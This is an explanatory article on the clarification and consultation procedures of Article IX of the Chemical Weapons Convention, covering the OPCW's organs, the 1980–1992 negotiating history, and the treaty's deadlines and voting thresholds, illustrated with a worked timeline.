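# Clarification and consultation under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its use as a model for AI compute agreements

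## The convention, the OPCW and the doubts Article IX deals with

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members, formally called States Parties, to destroy any stocks and weapons plants they have, under international inspection. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. It had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty.

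The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed the use of chemical weapons in war. But it did not ban owning them, and states attached so many reservations that it became largely a promise not to use them first, according to Ralf Trapp's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). (Trapp is a chemist who advised the convention's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.) The convention goes much further. In Article I, each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons (Irish Treaty Series, 2000).

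Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, "Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding", covers cases where one State Party doubts that another is complying with the convention. Such doubts are common partly because of how the convention defines a chemical weapon.

### A weapon by its purpose

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, because a list of banned substances would not have been enough. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all battlefield gases in the First World War, and all are used today to make ordinary commercial products. Any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient used to make one), is therefore a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do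 not depend on the chemical being poisonous; and law enforcement, including riot control. Shells and other devices specifically designed to spread such chemicals also count as weapons, whether or not they are filled.

Intent alone would be an easy excuse, so the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Fundamental Provisions*, describes this second condition as an objective element that guards against abuse of the intent element. (A National Authority is the government office through which a State Party deals with the OPCW.) Diplomats call the two conditions together the general purpose criterion. Trapp considers its great merit to be that it covers chemicals nobody has yet made.

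The drawback is that many worrying facts are ambiguous on their own. Chlorine cylinders at a waterworks are lawful. The same cylinders in a hangar on a military airfield may be lawful too, since the base may treat its own water. A satellite photograph will not settle whether they are, but an explanation of what the chlorine is for might, if its figures are consistent.

Even when a chemical attack is proven, it can be unclear whether a state broke the convention. Trapp gives the example of a citizen of a State Party who joins an insurgency abroad and uses a chemical weapon there. The state may have broken the convention by never passing a law against such use, or by failing to extend that law to its nationals overseas, or it may have met all its obligations and been unable to reach the man. The convention has no scale of severity for such cases, so other governments have to decide how seriously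 to take them and which procedure, if any, to use.

### Who is who at the OPCW

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets up three organs, the highest of which is the Conference of the States Parties. Every member has a seat and one vote, and the Conference normally meets for a week each year in The Hague. It adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council, appoints the Director-General and reviews compliance with the treaty. It first tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If members still disagree after a day's delay, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

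Between those yearly meetings, the Executive Council oversees compliance. It has 41 members, all States Parties, which the Conference elects for two-year terms. Its seats go by region (nine each for Africa and Asia, ten for Western Europe and others, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America), with some weight for states that have large chemical industries. A decision of substance needs two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. The Council has generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. When it takes up a doubt about compliance, it must consult the states involved, and it can ask a state to correct the problem within a set time.

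The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. Its head is the Director-General, who serves a four-year term that can be renewed once. Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland has held the post since July 2026 and is the first woman to do so, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Names New Director-General* (2026) reported when the members chose her. She and her staff may not take instructions from any government, but they depend on governments for money. In November 2026 she told the Conference that about 20 million euros, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived, and that she had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack of* (2026).

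The staff establish facts. The Council and the Conference, whose members are governments, consider the political question of what those facts mean for a state's compliance.

### What states declare and what inspectors check

The OPCW first learns about a state from what that state reports about itself. A new member must submit its first declaration within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for it. The declaration lists any chemical weapons, by agent and by container, and any plant that has made them since 1 January 1946. Each year the state also declares the parts of its civilian chemical industry that could be useful to a weapons maker. These include plants that exceed set thresholds for chemicals on the convention's three lists, called the Schedules, and larger plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals.

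Inspectors check declared weapons against the inventory, safeguard them, and monitor their destruction until every item has been destroyed and accounted for. They visit civilian plants occasionally to look over buildings and equipment, read records and interview staff, and may take samples to one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections. Trapp acknowledges that industrial chemistry involves too many substances and plants for the strict accounting that nuclear inspectors use. The method for civilian plants is closer to risk assessment with meaningful spot checks.

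This system has worked well for what it covers, which is declared sites and, in industry, mostly the chemicals on the Schedules. The ban also covers any unlisted toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and if it is kept at an undeclared site, routine inspections will not find it.

When inspectors have doubts of their own, the Secretariat first raises them with the state concerned. If that does not resolve them, Article VIII requires the Secretariat to inform the Council. Only a State Party can make a request under Article IX.

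### Ambiguity, concern and violation

A request for clarification can stem from an ambiguity, a concern about non-compliance or a finding of violation, and people often confuse the three. An ambiguity is a fact that fits a lawful explanation and an unlawful one equally well, so pointing it out is not yet an allegation. A concern about non-compliance goes further, because one state tells another that it may have broken the treaty. A finding of violation is the conclusion that the state did break it.

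The threshold for asking is low. A State Party may ask another directly about anything that may "cause doubt about compliance", and also about a related matter "which may be considered ambiguous". Requests through the Council have much the same scope. Because the same form of request covers both, a state can, on paper, ask about an ambiguity without implying that it suspects a violation. A state may also ask the Council to help clear up doubts about itself. Challenge inspections are more restricted. Their sole purpose is to resolve questions about possible non-compliance, and the requesting state must supply the information behind its concern and refrain from unfounded requests, so an ambiguity alone would be a weak basis for one.

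The Convention is not entirely clear about who decides whether a party has violated it. Some negotiators held that each government should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. According to Dorn and Scott (2000), the United States insisted that the OPCW should not vote on whether a party is complying. Trapp infers that the Council does have this power, because the treaty lets it decide by majority, whereas the Conference must first seek consensus. That seems right for a challenge inspection, after which the Council has to address "whether any non-compliance has occurred". The inference is weaker for other cases, although Article VIII does list "cases of non-compliance" among the Council's business, which would be odd if nobody could establish one. Neither Article VIII nor Article IX stops a government from reaching and announcing its own verdict.

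Governments often do this. In November 2026, Britain used all three levels in one speech, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It stated categorically that Russian forces were using riot control agents against Ukraine, in breach of Article I. This was Britain's judgement, based on a Ukrainian national report. The speech also called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" as the necessary next step, so the OPCW had not yet identified them. On Sudan, Britain expressed concern but added "if substantiated". It noted allegations about other places and asked the Secretariat to keep watching.

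### Four options under Article IX, and the routes outside it

Article IX gives a State Party four ways to pursue a doubt about another state. It can ask the other state directly (a bilateral request), ask the Executive Council to obtain an answer (a Council request), seek a special session of the Conference, or demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any place under the other state's jurisdiction or control. States should try to talk first "whenever possible", but the right to an inspection does not depend on their doing so.

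There are other ways to pursue a suspicion, and all the best-known OPCW investigations have used them. The mildest is the technical assistance visit, which rests solely on a line in Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), under which the Secretariat provides "technical assistance and technical evaluation" to States Parties, including the evaluation of chemicals. A state requests a visit, usually on its own soil, and the experts can identify a substance but do not rule on who used it. Britain used this route to have the OPCW confirm its identification of the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018. A visit is quick and needs no other state's consent, but for the same reason it obliges no other state to answer anything.

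An investigation of alleged use is a heavier procedure, and a state can start one in two ways. Under Article X, a state that believes it is the victim of a chemical attack asks the OPCW for assistance, and the Director-General starts an investigation without a Council vote. The team establishes whether chemical weapons were used but, according to a fact sheet by the International Peace Institute, a think tank, need not identify who used them. Under Article IX, any State Party can accuse another of using chemical weapons and request a challenge inspection on that ground. This kind of investigation can establish whether the accused state used them. According to the fact sheet, the Council votes on such a request, which could mislead, because the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it. No state had used either route by 2019, when Trapp wrote.

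There was no shortage of allegations. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) described their growing number over the previous few years as a matter of great concern. Instead, the OPCW improvised, above all in the Syrian war. In 2014 the Director-General used his general authority to set up a Fact-Finding Mission. He agreed its terms with the Syrian government in an exchange of letters, and the Council later endorsed them. The mission could conclude that an attack with toxic chemicals had taken place, but it had no mandate to name the attacker. A separate team dealt with gaps in the Syrian declaration. Trapp sees a drawback in the flexibility of this approach. Because the members had never negotiated rules for these missions, the missions' conclusions were easier to attack, and Syria and Russia did attack them.

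In 2015 the Security Council created a joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW to name the attackers, but it lapsed in 2017 after Russian vetoes. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the Secretariat, which set up the Investigation and Identification Team. The team works on Syrian cases under that standing mandate and needs no new request from any state. It gathers evidence and identifies those responsible, and the Council and the Conference decide how to respond. For attacks elsewhere, the same decision lets the Director-General provide expertise to a State Party that asks for help in finding the perpetrators. Some members still regard the decision as an amendment of the treaty by majority vote.

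Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference decides on the consequences once the facts are established. If a state ignores a request from the Council to put things right, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights under the Convention until it complies, but it cannot expel the state. Where prohibited activities may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures to the members. It must bring the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

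Trapp wrote in 2019 that no one had ever invoked this article. But in 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in both the Conference and the Council, after an OPCW investigation found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. It was the first sanction of its kind against a member, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). In July 2026, after the fall of President Bashar Assad, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. DW attributed the decision to what the OPCW called a "significant change in circumstances".

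## How the procedure was negotiated, 1980–1992

Governments negotiated the convention at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum of 40 states that decided by consensus. This forum is separate from the Conference of the States Parties, which the convention later created. Most delegations belonged to a Western group, a Socialist group around the Soviet Union, or the Group of 21, a bloc of neutral and non-aligned countries such as India, Egypt and Sweden. China belonged to none of the three.

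In March 1980 the forum set up a working group on chemical weapons. From 1984 the delegates kept a joint draft, the "rolling text", in which they could bracket any passage that one of them still opposed. Bernauer (1990), then a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, described their progress up to December 1989 in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

### What the earlier treaties lacked

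Under Article V of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, members undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty, either directly or through UN procedures. But the clause sets no deadline for a reply, and the treaty has no organisation to pass on questions and no inspectors. A state that remains suspicious can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

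The "yellow rain" dispute, named for the yellow droplets that refugees described, exposed these gaps. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, which the 1972 treaty bans, in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Moscow denied the charge, UN experts could not settle it, and some scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The United States had no treaty right to visit the sites of the alleged attacks, and the Soviet Union had no agreed way to clear itself.

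US Vice-President George Bush raised the reports from South-East Asia and Afghanistan in Geneva on 18 April 1984. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he blamed the continued use of chemical weapons partly on the lack of effective verification in the Geneva Protocol and the 1972 treaty. He also complained that some UN members had "prevented or impeded enquiries".

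Chemical weapons worried Western governments more than biological ones because armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly, whereas military planners in the early 1970s thought biological weapons too unpredictable to be attractive. The United States and Britain in particular would therefore not accept another treaty as simple as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The first paragraph of Article IX still follows the old consultation formula closely, but the deadlines, the role for the Council and the inspections are additions.

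### The American draft of 1984

Bush had brought a complete draft treaty with him. It supplied the structure of the rolling text and, according to Bernauer, delegates almost copied most of its provisions on consultation. The 1989 version of the rolling text required states to answer a request for clarification with enough information to clear the matter up. In September 1991 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still described the text under negotiation as based on the American proposal of 1984 (*Arms Control*, 1991).

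The controversial part was what Bush called an "open invitation" to inspectors. He said that a ban required assurance that states had destroyed all their declared stocks and factories, and that they had no undeclared ones. Inspectors stationed at known sites could confirm the destruction but could not find hidden stocks or factories, which Bush thought were easy to conceal. He therefore proposed that each member open its facilities to international inspection at short notice, so that the risk of being caught would deter cheating.

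Bush offered access to all military, government-owned or government-controlled facilities. Bernauer summarises the proposal more broadly, as inspection "anytime, anywhere", without a right of refusal. Bush's wording would have covered practically every chemical plant in the Soviet Union, whereas much of the industry in the United States was in private hands. The 1992 text removed this imbalance by extending the right to any facility or location on a state's territory or under its control.

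The American draft also included a Fact-Finding Panel that would decide whether an inspection could go ahead. Its five members would be the United States, the Soviet Union, and one country each from the Western, Socialist and non-aligned groups. Most delegations in every bloc objected because they thought the panel discriminated against countries without a seat and would often give the non-aligned member the deciding vote. Some also doubted that it was compatible with a right to inspect anywhere and at any time. In September 1989 the head of the American delegation said that his government still formally supported the panel but that it did not seem to have much support.

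### The Soviet change of position

The Soviet ambassador, Viktor Issraelyan, answered Bush on the same day in 1984. He listed challenge inspections among the methods his government accepted, and accused Washington of using verification to block agreements on other weapons. A Soviet publication reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive was harsher, claiming that the Americans had designed their draft to rule out progress. Moscow and Washington disagreed on the decisive point of how a challenge inspection would work, because the Socialist countries held that the state receiving the request must make the final decision on access.

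In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise under which a state could, in exceptional cases, offer an alternative to full access. Delegates discussed alternatives such as entry to part of a site, observation from outside, photographs, and samples from the surroundings. The United States did not support the plan and proposed "managed access" instead. Inspectors would still enter the site, but the host could point out sensitive equipment, papers and areas and suggest how to conduct the visit. The inspectors could accept those suggestions if they thought them adequate for their task. Bernauer credits the term "managed access" to the United States, although the British proposal had introduced the idea of substitutes for entry.

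The Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in stages. It first agreed that a state should not refuse an inspection at a site of reported chemical weapons use or at a facility it had already declared. In the second half of 1987 it accepted compulsory challenge inspections at all facilities, which went further than the British compromise. By then East and West had also agreed on inspections in the 1986 Stockholm Agreement on military activities in Europe, and they were about to do so in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Poland's delegate told the Conference on Disarmament that Poland had carried out a trial inspection at two Soviet military facilities on Polish soil in April 1991.

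The Soviet concession settled the principle between East and West, but Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China had all been reluctant to support challenge inspections, since a request implies an accusation or at least a suspicion. At the end of 1989 the rolling text still had no agreed provisions on the subject.

### The Western retreat over secrets

Delegations from every bloc feared that a state might demand an inspection to embarrass a rival or to collect military and commercial intelligence. Bush had acknowledged in 1984 that every government has secrets and said that the United States would accept the drawbacks of openness, but by 1991 it no longer wanted to accept all of them.

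On 15 July 1991 the United States presented a new proposal for challenge inspections, co-sponsored by Britain, Australia and Japan. Ten days later an MP asked the British government whether it still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". In the reply printed in Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, the minister Douglas Hogg called "intrusive challenge inspections" an essential element of the treaty but did not repeat the MP's phrase. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, the Bush administration had admitted that letting inspectors go anywhere at any time was unrealistic. Heritage, a conservative think tank in Washington, opposed the treaty and had reason to stress the admission, but Hogg's answer and the 1992 treaty text are both consistent with it.

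That text combines the British and American ideas. The inspected state must give access within the site, but only to establish facts relevant to the concern. It may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the convention. It may also propose an alternative to full access, but must then make every reasonable effort to agree on the arrangements with the inspectors.

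In 1989 delegates disagreed about what should happen if the two states could not agree on an alternative to full access. Most Western and Socialist countries wanted the inspectors to then get full access. China and India had some sympathy for letting the inspectors decide, and some members of the Group of 21 wanted to report the matter to the Executive Council. Article IX does not say who should break such a deadlock, so the inspectors and their hosts have to resolve the hardest part of the secrecy problem during the inspection.

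### What changed between 1989 and 1992

The chairman of the chemical weapons committee circulated a revised text on 22 June 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992, CD/CW/WP.400/Rev.1). Its Article IX contains no brackets and already has every deadline and voting rule found in the treaty. The second revision, issued on 10 August, changed only the article's wording and paragraph order. For instance, the passage on alternatives to full access moved from paragraph 12 to paragraph 20. The Conference adopted the final draft on 3 September 1992, according to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy's *The Structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Article IX of the treaty keeps the deadlines, votes and paragraph order of the August draft.

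The important changes therefore came between the end of 1989 and June 1992:

| Point | End of 1989, according to Bernauer | Rev.1, Rev.2 and the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Talking before other steps | States must make every possible effort to resolve doubts by consultation | States "should, whenever possible, first" do so |
| Reply to a bilateral request | Sufficient information; no deadline mentioned | 10 days, with an explanation of how the information resolves the matter |
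| Reply to a Council request | 7 days | 10 days |
| Special session of the Conference | If two months pass without a solution, or sooner if urgent | If 60 days pass without a solution, or sooner if urgent |
| Filter for challenge inspections | Not agreed | Three quarters of all Council members can stop one within 12 hours |
| Observer from the requesting state | The inspected state must admit the observer | The inspected state can refuse, and the report records the refusal |
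| Who assesses the result | Not agreed | The Council reviews the report and addresses whether non-compliance has occurred |

Some of these changes favour the state under suspicion, which gained three days to answer the Council and the option of refusing an observer. But a state that asks a question directly gained the right to a reasoned answer by a firm deadline. Inspections are also harder to block under the treaty than they would have been under the American panel, which would have had to approve each one. The two states in the dispute cannot vote in the Council. The Council may stop a request only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention, and its deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

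Delegates had proposed other safeguards against abuse, including a quota on how many inspections a state could request and how many it had to receive. In 1987 the Soviet Union suggested compensating victims of abusive requests, but it did not define abuse or the form of compensation. Bernauer thought it more manageable to make the requesting state pay if the inspection proved no violation. He compared this with the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, under which the requesting state normally pays for a special inspection. The Convention has no such quota, but it keeps part of the payment idea by requiring the Council, in a case of abuse, to examine whether the requesting state should bear any of the cost.

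The other late bargain concerned who would judge the inspection results. Most Western and Socialist states shared the American objection to a vote on compliance and wanted the state that requested the inspection to draw its own conclusion. France argued that the process should stop once that state was satisfied. India objected that the requesting and inspected states might declare the matter closed for political reasons despite a violation. The treaty gives the Council the review that some members of the Group of 21 wanted, but governments remained free to judge for themselves, so the Western states lost little in practice.

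### Why states "should" talk first

Bernauer does not attribute the demand for compulsory clarification to any particular delegation. Judging by their position on inspections, the countries with the clearest motive were those reluctant about challenge inspections, above all India, China, Argentina, Brazil and Yugoslavia, because a compulsory round of questions would have had to come before any inspection. The firm duty to consult in the 1989 text may well have come from the United States, as most of the surrounding provisions did.

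Negotiators probably softened the requirement because making every inspection wait for clarification would have shown a guilty state what its accuser suspected and given it more than a week to clear the site. A request through the Council can take 12 days to produce one answer: one day to forward the question, ten for the reply and one to pass it back. A challenge inspection can begin with 12 hours' notice to the inspected state.

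Because of that danger, delegates had provided by 1989 for inspectors to patrol a site's perimeter, stand at its exits and search vehicles, so that nobody could remove evidence once the notice arrived. They were also considering whether the requesting state could withhold the name of the site until the inspectors had landed. These precautions would have been of little use if the states had first been required to exchange letters about the site.

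The paragraph on bilateral requests therefore opens "Without prejudice to the right of any State Party to request a challenge inspection". The word "first" puts talks before inspection, as those who preferred talks wanted, but "should, whenever possible" lets a state depart from that order. A state that receives a request "shall" reply within ten days, even if the state that asked could have gone straight to an inspection.

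## The clarification steps in the treaty text

The first seven paragraphs of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention deal with questions and answers, and the other eighteen deal with challenge inspections. The first seven contain five time limits. Four govern a state's first answer, whether it replies directly to another state or through the Executive Council. Under the fifth, a state that is still in doubt after 60 days can turn to the Conference. The steps between the first answer and the Conference have no time limits.

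### The general duty to consult

Paragraph 1 obliges States Parties to consult and cooperate on any matter that one of them raises about the convention's purpose or how members carry it out, such as a late declaration or a suspected weapon. They can do this directly, through the OPCW, or through other international procedures such as those of the United Nations.

Paragraph 1 sets no form or deadline for consultation, so a state can satisfy it by talking in almost any setting. Trapp describes this kind of consultation as a general obligation of states and arguably a natural part of settling disputes peacefully. If so, members would have this duty even without the Convention, and Article IX adds to it only in the paragraphs that follow.

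### Asking the other state directly

Paragraph 2 requires a state that receives a bilateral request to reply as soon as it can, and within ten days at the latest. It does not provide for an extension, and the same deadline applies whether the question concerns one shipment or a whole abandoned weapons programme.

The requesting state only has to believe that something causes doubt. The recipient cannot refuse to reply because it finds the doubt unreasonable, and the requesting state does not have to send evidence, as it would when requesting a challenge inspection. Paragraph 2 also does not prescribe a form for the request. A note verbale (a formal unsigned diplomatic note) would qualify, but a minister's spoken question to an ambassador might too, since the request does not have to cite Article IX. This informality makes it easy to ask, but two governments can disagree about whether the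 ten-day deadline for a reply ever started.

A reply must contain "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and explain how that information resolves the matter. Suppose that State A has satellite photographs of chlorine cylinders in a hangar at State B's military airfield, and asks what they are for. The answer "water treatment" would hardly be sufficient. B would have to supply figures, such as how much water the base treats, how much chlorine that takes and how many cylinders it has bought and returned, and show that they account for the cylinders in the photographs. Without the duty to explain, B could send its purchase records and leave A to work out whether they account for the cylinders.

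Two states may also agree on inspections or any other procedure between themselves. B could invite A's chemists to the hangar without involving the OPCW. The agreement does not affect other states' rights, so State C could still ask B the same question, or demand a challenge inspection, even after A said it was satisfied.

### Asking through the Executive Council

Paragraph 3 lets a state ask the Council to help clarify a situation, and the Council must then provide "appropriate information in its possession", though the text sets no deadline. The Council may not have much to provide. *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Dorn and Scott, 1995) explains that the Director-General keeps routine inspection reports confidential unless they contain unresolved doubts or signs of a breach. If B never declared the airfield, no inspector will have made a routine visit, and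 the Council may know less about it than A does.

Paragraph 4 sets out the main procedure. A asks the Council to obtain clarification from B. The Council must forward the request through the Director-General within 24 hours of receiving it. B must answer as soon as possible, and at most ten days after it receives the request. The Council takes note of the answer and passes it to A within 24 hours.

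The Council has no power to reject or rewrite A's question. It also has little time to discuss the question, because the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) normally require 72 hours' notice of a meeting. The rules allow shorter notice where the convention demands it, but forwarding a letter does not require a meeting. Trapp describes the Council's role under paragraph 4 as that of "interlocutor and mediator", but in the first round it only passes on messages, and any mediation comes later.

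Paragraph 4 requires B to provide "the clarification" but, unlike the rule for bilateral requests, does not say that the information must be sufficient or that B must explain how it resolves the matter. A could reasonably argue that the same standard applies because the purpose is the same, but B has some room to offer less. A can avoid the argument by also sending B a bilateral request on the same day, which Article IX does not forbid.

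If A finds the answer inadequate, it has the right to have the Council obtain further clarification. To do this, the Council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, drawn from the Secretariat or, if it lacks suitable staff, from elsewhere, to examine "all available information and data" and submit a factual report. Dorn and Scott note that the group has no right to inspect anything on site. It cannot count the cylinders, for example, but it can compare B's answer with B's declarations, earlier inspection reports and whatever A supplies.

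If A is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. Any state involved may take part, even if it is not one of the Council's 41 members. The Council must consider the matter and "may recommend any measure it deems appropriate to resolve the situation".

Paragraph 4 makes this session available once A has received clarification "under subparagraphs (d) and (e)", which cover the further clarification and the group of experts. Since the Council may decide not to set up a group, B could argue that A is not yet entitled to the session. The Council's rules of procedure remove most of this difficulty by requiring the Council to meet whenever any member of the OPCW asks it to help clarify a doubtful situation or to obtain clarification from another state. A can therefore get a meeting as soon as it makes its request, but it must attach a memorandum explaining the matter.

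Dorn and Scott think the Council can probably recommend only further fact-finding at this stage, because the heading of Article IX is "Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding". The heading is weak evidence for that limit, since the text allows "any measure". The limit would also matter little in practice, because Article VIII, paragraph 36, separately empowers the Council to request that a state correct a problem within a specified time, to bring the matter to the Conference, and to recommend action to it. The same members could adopt such a request at the same meeting.

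Under paragraph 5, a state whose conduct has raised doubts can ask the Council to clarify the situation. Dorn and Scott expected accused states to use this right almost every time the Council considered a possible violation, hoping for a resolution that cleared them. The Council must respond, but only with "such assistance as appropriate", so it does not have to rule on whether the state complied.

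Paragraph 6 requires the Council to inform the States Parties of any request for clarification under Article IX. Read literally, this includes bilateral requests, but neither state has to send the Council a copy, so it may not know about them. The paragraph does not mention answers. If a state requests clarification through the Council, the answer goes to that state and the Council's members, while the roughly 150 other States Parties are only entitled to know that the request was made. After a challenge inspection, by contrast, the Director-General must send the final report to every State Party.

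### The 60-day rule

Under paragraph 7, a state can request a special session of the Conference if its doubt about possible non-compliance "has not been resolved within 60 days" after it submits a request to the Council, or earlier if it believes the doubt is urgent. The Conference must then consider the matter and, like the Council, may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate. A bilateral request does not start the 60 days, however long the two states correspond.

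Paragraph 7, on requests to the Conference, covers only doubts or concerns about possible non-compliance, whereas a state can also ask the Council to clarify an ambiguous situation. A state that wants to take an ambiguity to the Conference would have to present it as a concern, which makes it more of an accusation.

The request must also satisfy Article VIII, paragraph 12(c), of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires one member to request a special session and one third of the members to support the request. With 193 members, that means 65 must support it. The session must begin within 30 days after the Director-General receives the request, unless the request specifies otherwise.

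Paragraph 12(c) itself has no waiting period and allows a session on any subject connected with the treaty, so a state with enough supporters could call one on the first day. The 60 days are therefore not much of a legal barrier. They matter more politically, since a state that has waited can tell potential supporters that it gave the quieter methods a fair chance.

### A request submitted on 1 June

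The calendar below follows A's question about the chlorine cylinders. A asks B directly on 22 May, waits the full ten days without getting a satisfactory reply, and submits a request to the Council on 1 June. The calendar assumes that each later step takes the maximum time allowed.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | A sends B a bilateral request | – |
| 1 June | B's reply is due; A submits its Council request | 10 days after the bilateral request |
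| 2 June | The Council forwards the request through the Director-General | 24 hours after receipt |
| 12 June | B answers the Council | 10 days after B receives the request |
| 13 June | The Council passes the answer to A | 24 hours after receipt |
| After 13 June | A requests further clarification, and B provides it | None stated |
| After 13 June | The Council may have a group of experts set up, which then reports | None |
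| After 13 June | A requests a special session of the Council | None, but normally at least 72 hours' notice |
| 31 July | The 60th day after the Council request | 60 days after submission |
| 1 August | A requests a special session of the Conference, with 65 supporters | None |
| 31 August | Last day for the session to begin | 30 days after the Director-General receives the request |

The first round through the Council takes at most 12 days. That leaves 48 days before the 60-day mark for the more demanding work of obtaining a second answer, producing the experts' report and holding a debate among governments. This could all be done in time if everyone hurried. But if B took a month over its second answer, the experts would have very little time to examine it before 31 July.

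A could argue that the limits of 24 hours and ten days also apply to a request for further clarification, since it too asks the Council to obtain clarification from another state. The paragraph is unclear on this point, but A can get the same deadlines by submitting a new request with more precise questions. The 60 days from the original request would continue to run.

B also cannot postpone the Conference by answering slowly, because the 60 days run from A's submission and not from B's last letter. Slow answers only leave the Conference with less information. If A thinks the matter is urgent and already has 65 supporters on 1 June, it can request a session of the Conference that day, and the session must begin by 1 July. A can also request a challenge inspection at any point.

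### The votes each step needs

A state can ask questions without anyone's permission. It needs other states' support only when it wants the Council or the Conference to do more than pass on a letter or hold a meeting.

| Step | Votes or support needed |
|---|---|
| Bilateral request | None |
| Forwarding a Council request and returning the answer | None |
| Request for further clarification | None |
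| Group of experts | 28 of the 41 Council members |
| Meeting of the Council on the matter | None; any State Party can request it |
| Recommendation by the Council, or a request that a state correct a problem | 28 of the 41 Council members |
| Special session of the Conference | One third of the members (65 of 193), or a request by the Council |
| Recommendation by the Conference | Consensus if possible; otherwise two thirds of those present and voting |

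B's allies might prefer to block the group of experts, since it is the only step before a challenge inspection that produces independent findings. Any 14 members can do this by withholding their votes, even if A argues that setting up a group is a matter of procedure, which needs only a simple majority of all members, or 21 votes. Under Article VIII, paragraph 29, when members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, the Council treats it as substance unless a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, decides otherwise.

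If B sits on the Council, it can be one of the 14, because nothing in paragraph 4 prevents it from voting on whether experts should examine its own answers. The rule for stopping a challenge inspection, which takes 31 votes, is stricter because neither state in the dispute may vote. An involved state without a Council seat can take part in the special session but cannot vote.

Under its rules of procedure, the Council may not reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two thirds of all its members agree. If the Council voted down a group of experts on 20 June, A could not normally bring the proposal back until 20 October, well after the 60 days had passed. The Council also cannot vote on a proposal that costs money until the Director-General has reported on the cost. The convention's deadlines override that rule, but the convention sets no deadline for the group of experts.

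The Council decides by a two-thirds majority, whereas the Conference must first seek consensus. One explanation, reported by Trapp, is that cases of possible non-compliance need prompt decisions, which a consensus rule could easily block. The two-thirds rule prevents a single state from vetoing a decision. But a determined minority can still cause delay, because the two-thirds is counted from all 41 members and the Council usually tries to reach consensus anyway.

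The Conference is harder to convene than the Executive Council, but its voting rule is easier to satisfy. If a 24-hour delay does not produce consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, so absences and abstentions do not help the accused state as long as at least 97 members attend. In June 2018, when the Conference directed the Secretariat to identify attackers, 82 of the 106 members voting were in favour, and 71 votes were needed.

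That session is also an example of the one-third rule. Eleven countries requested it, and the OPCW (2018) announced that more than the required 64 of the convention's 192 members at the time had concurred. The Council discussed the request on 4 June, and the session opened on 26 June. It is less clear whether the state making a request counts towards the third. Article VIII refers to a request by one member "supported by" one third, which could mean one third in addition to the requesting state. The OPCW's website describes the condition as a request by one third of all States Parties, which would include the requesting state. The difference of one state will rarely matter, but it could decide whether a request with barely enough support succeeds.

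The Council can also request a special session of the Conference, which takes 28 votes if members treat the request as a matter of substance. A state with strong support in the Council but little elsewhere might find this easier than collecting 65 signatures, although a Council willing to request a session would probably also have been willing to set up a group of experts.

### Who decides whether an answer is sufficient

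Paragraph 2 requires sufficient information but does not specify who judges whether a reply contains it. Paragraph 4 leaves that judgment to the state that asked, which may request more if it "deems the clarification to be inadequate", and may call for a special session of the Council if it considers the further clarification unsatisfactory. A can therefore go on to the next step even if B insists that the question is closed.

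A still has no authority to decide whether B has broken the treaty. Suppose B replies on the tenth day with one page stating that the chlorine is for water treatment and that the base's records are secret. A thinks this violates paragraph 2, and B disagrees. Under Article VIII, the Council could take up the disagreement as a concern about compliance and, with 28 votes, request a fuller answer by a set date. Without those votes, the disagreement would continue.

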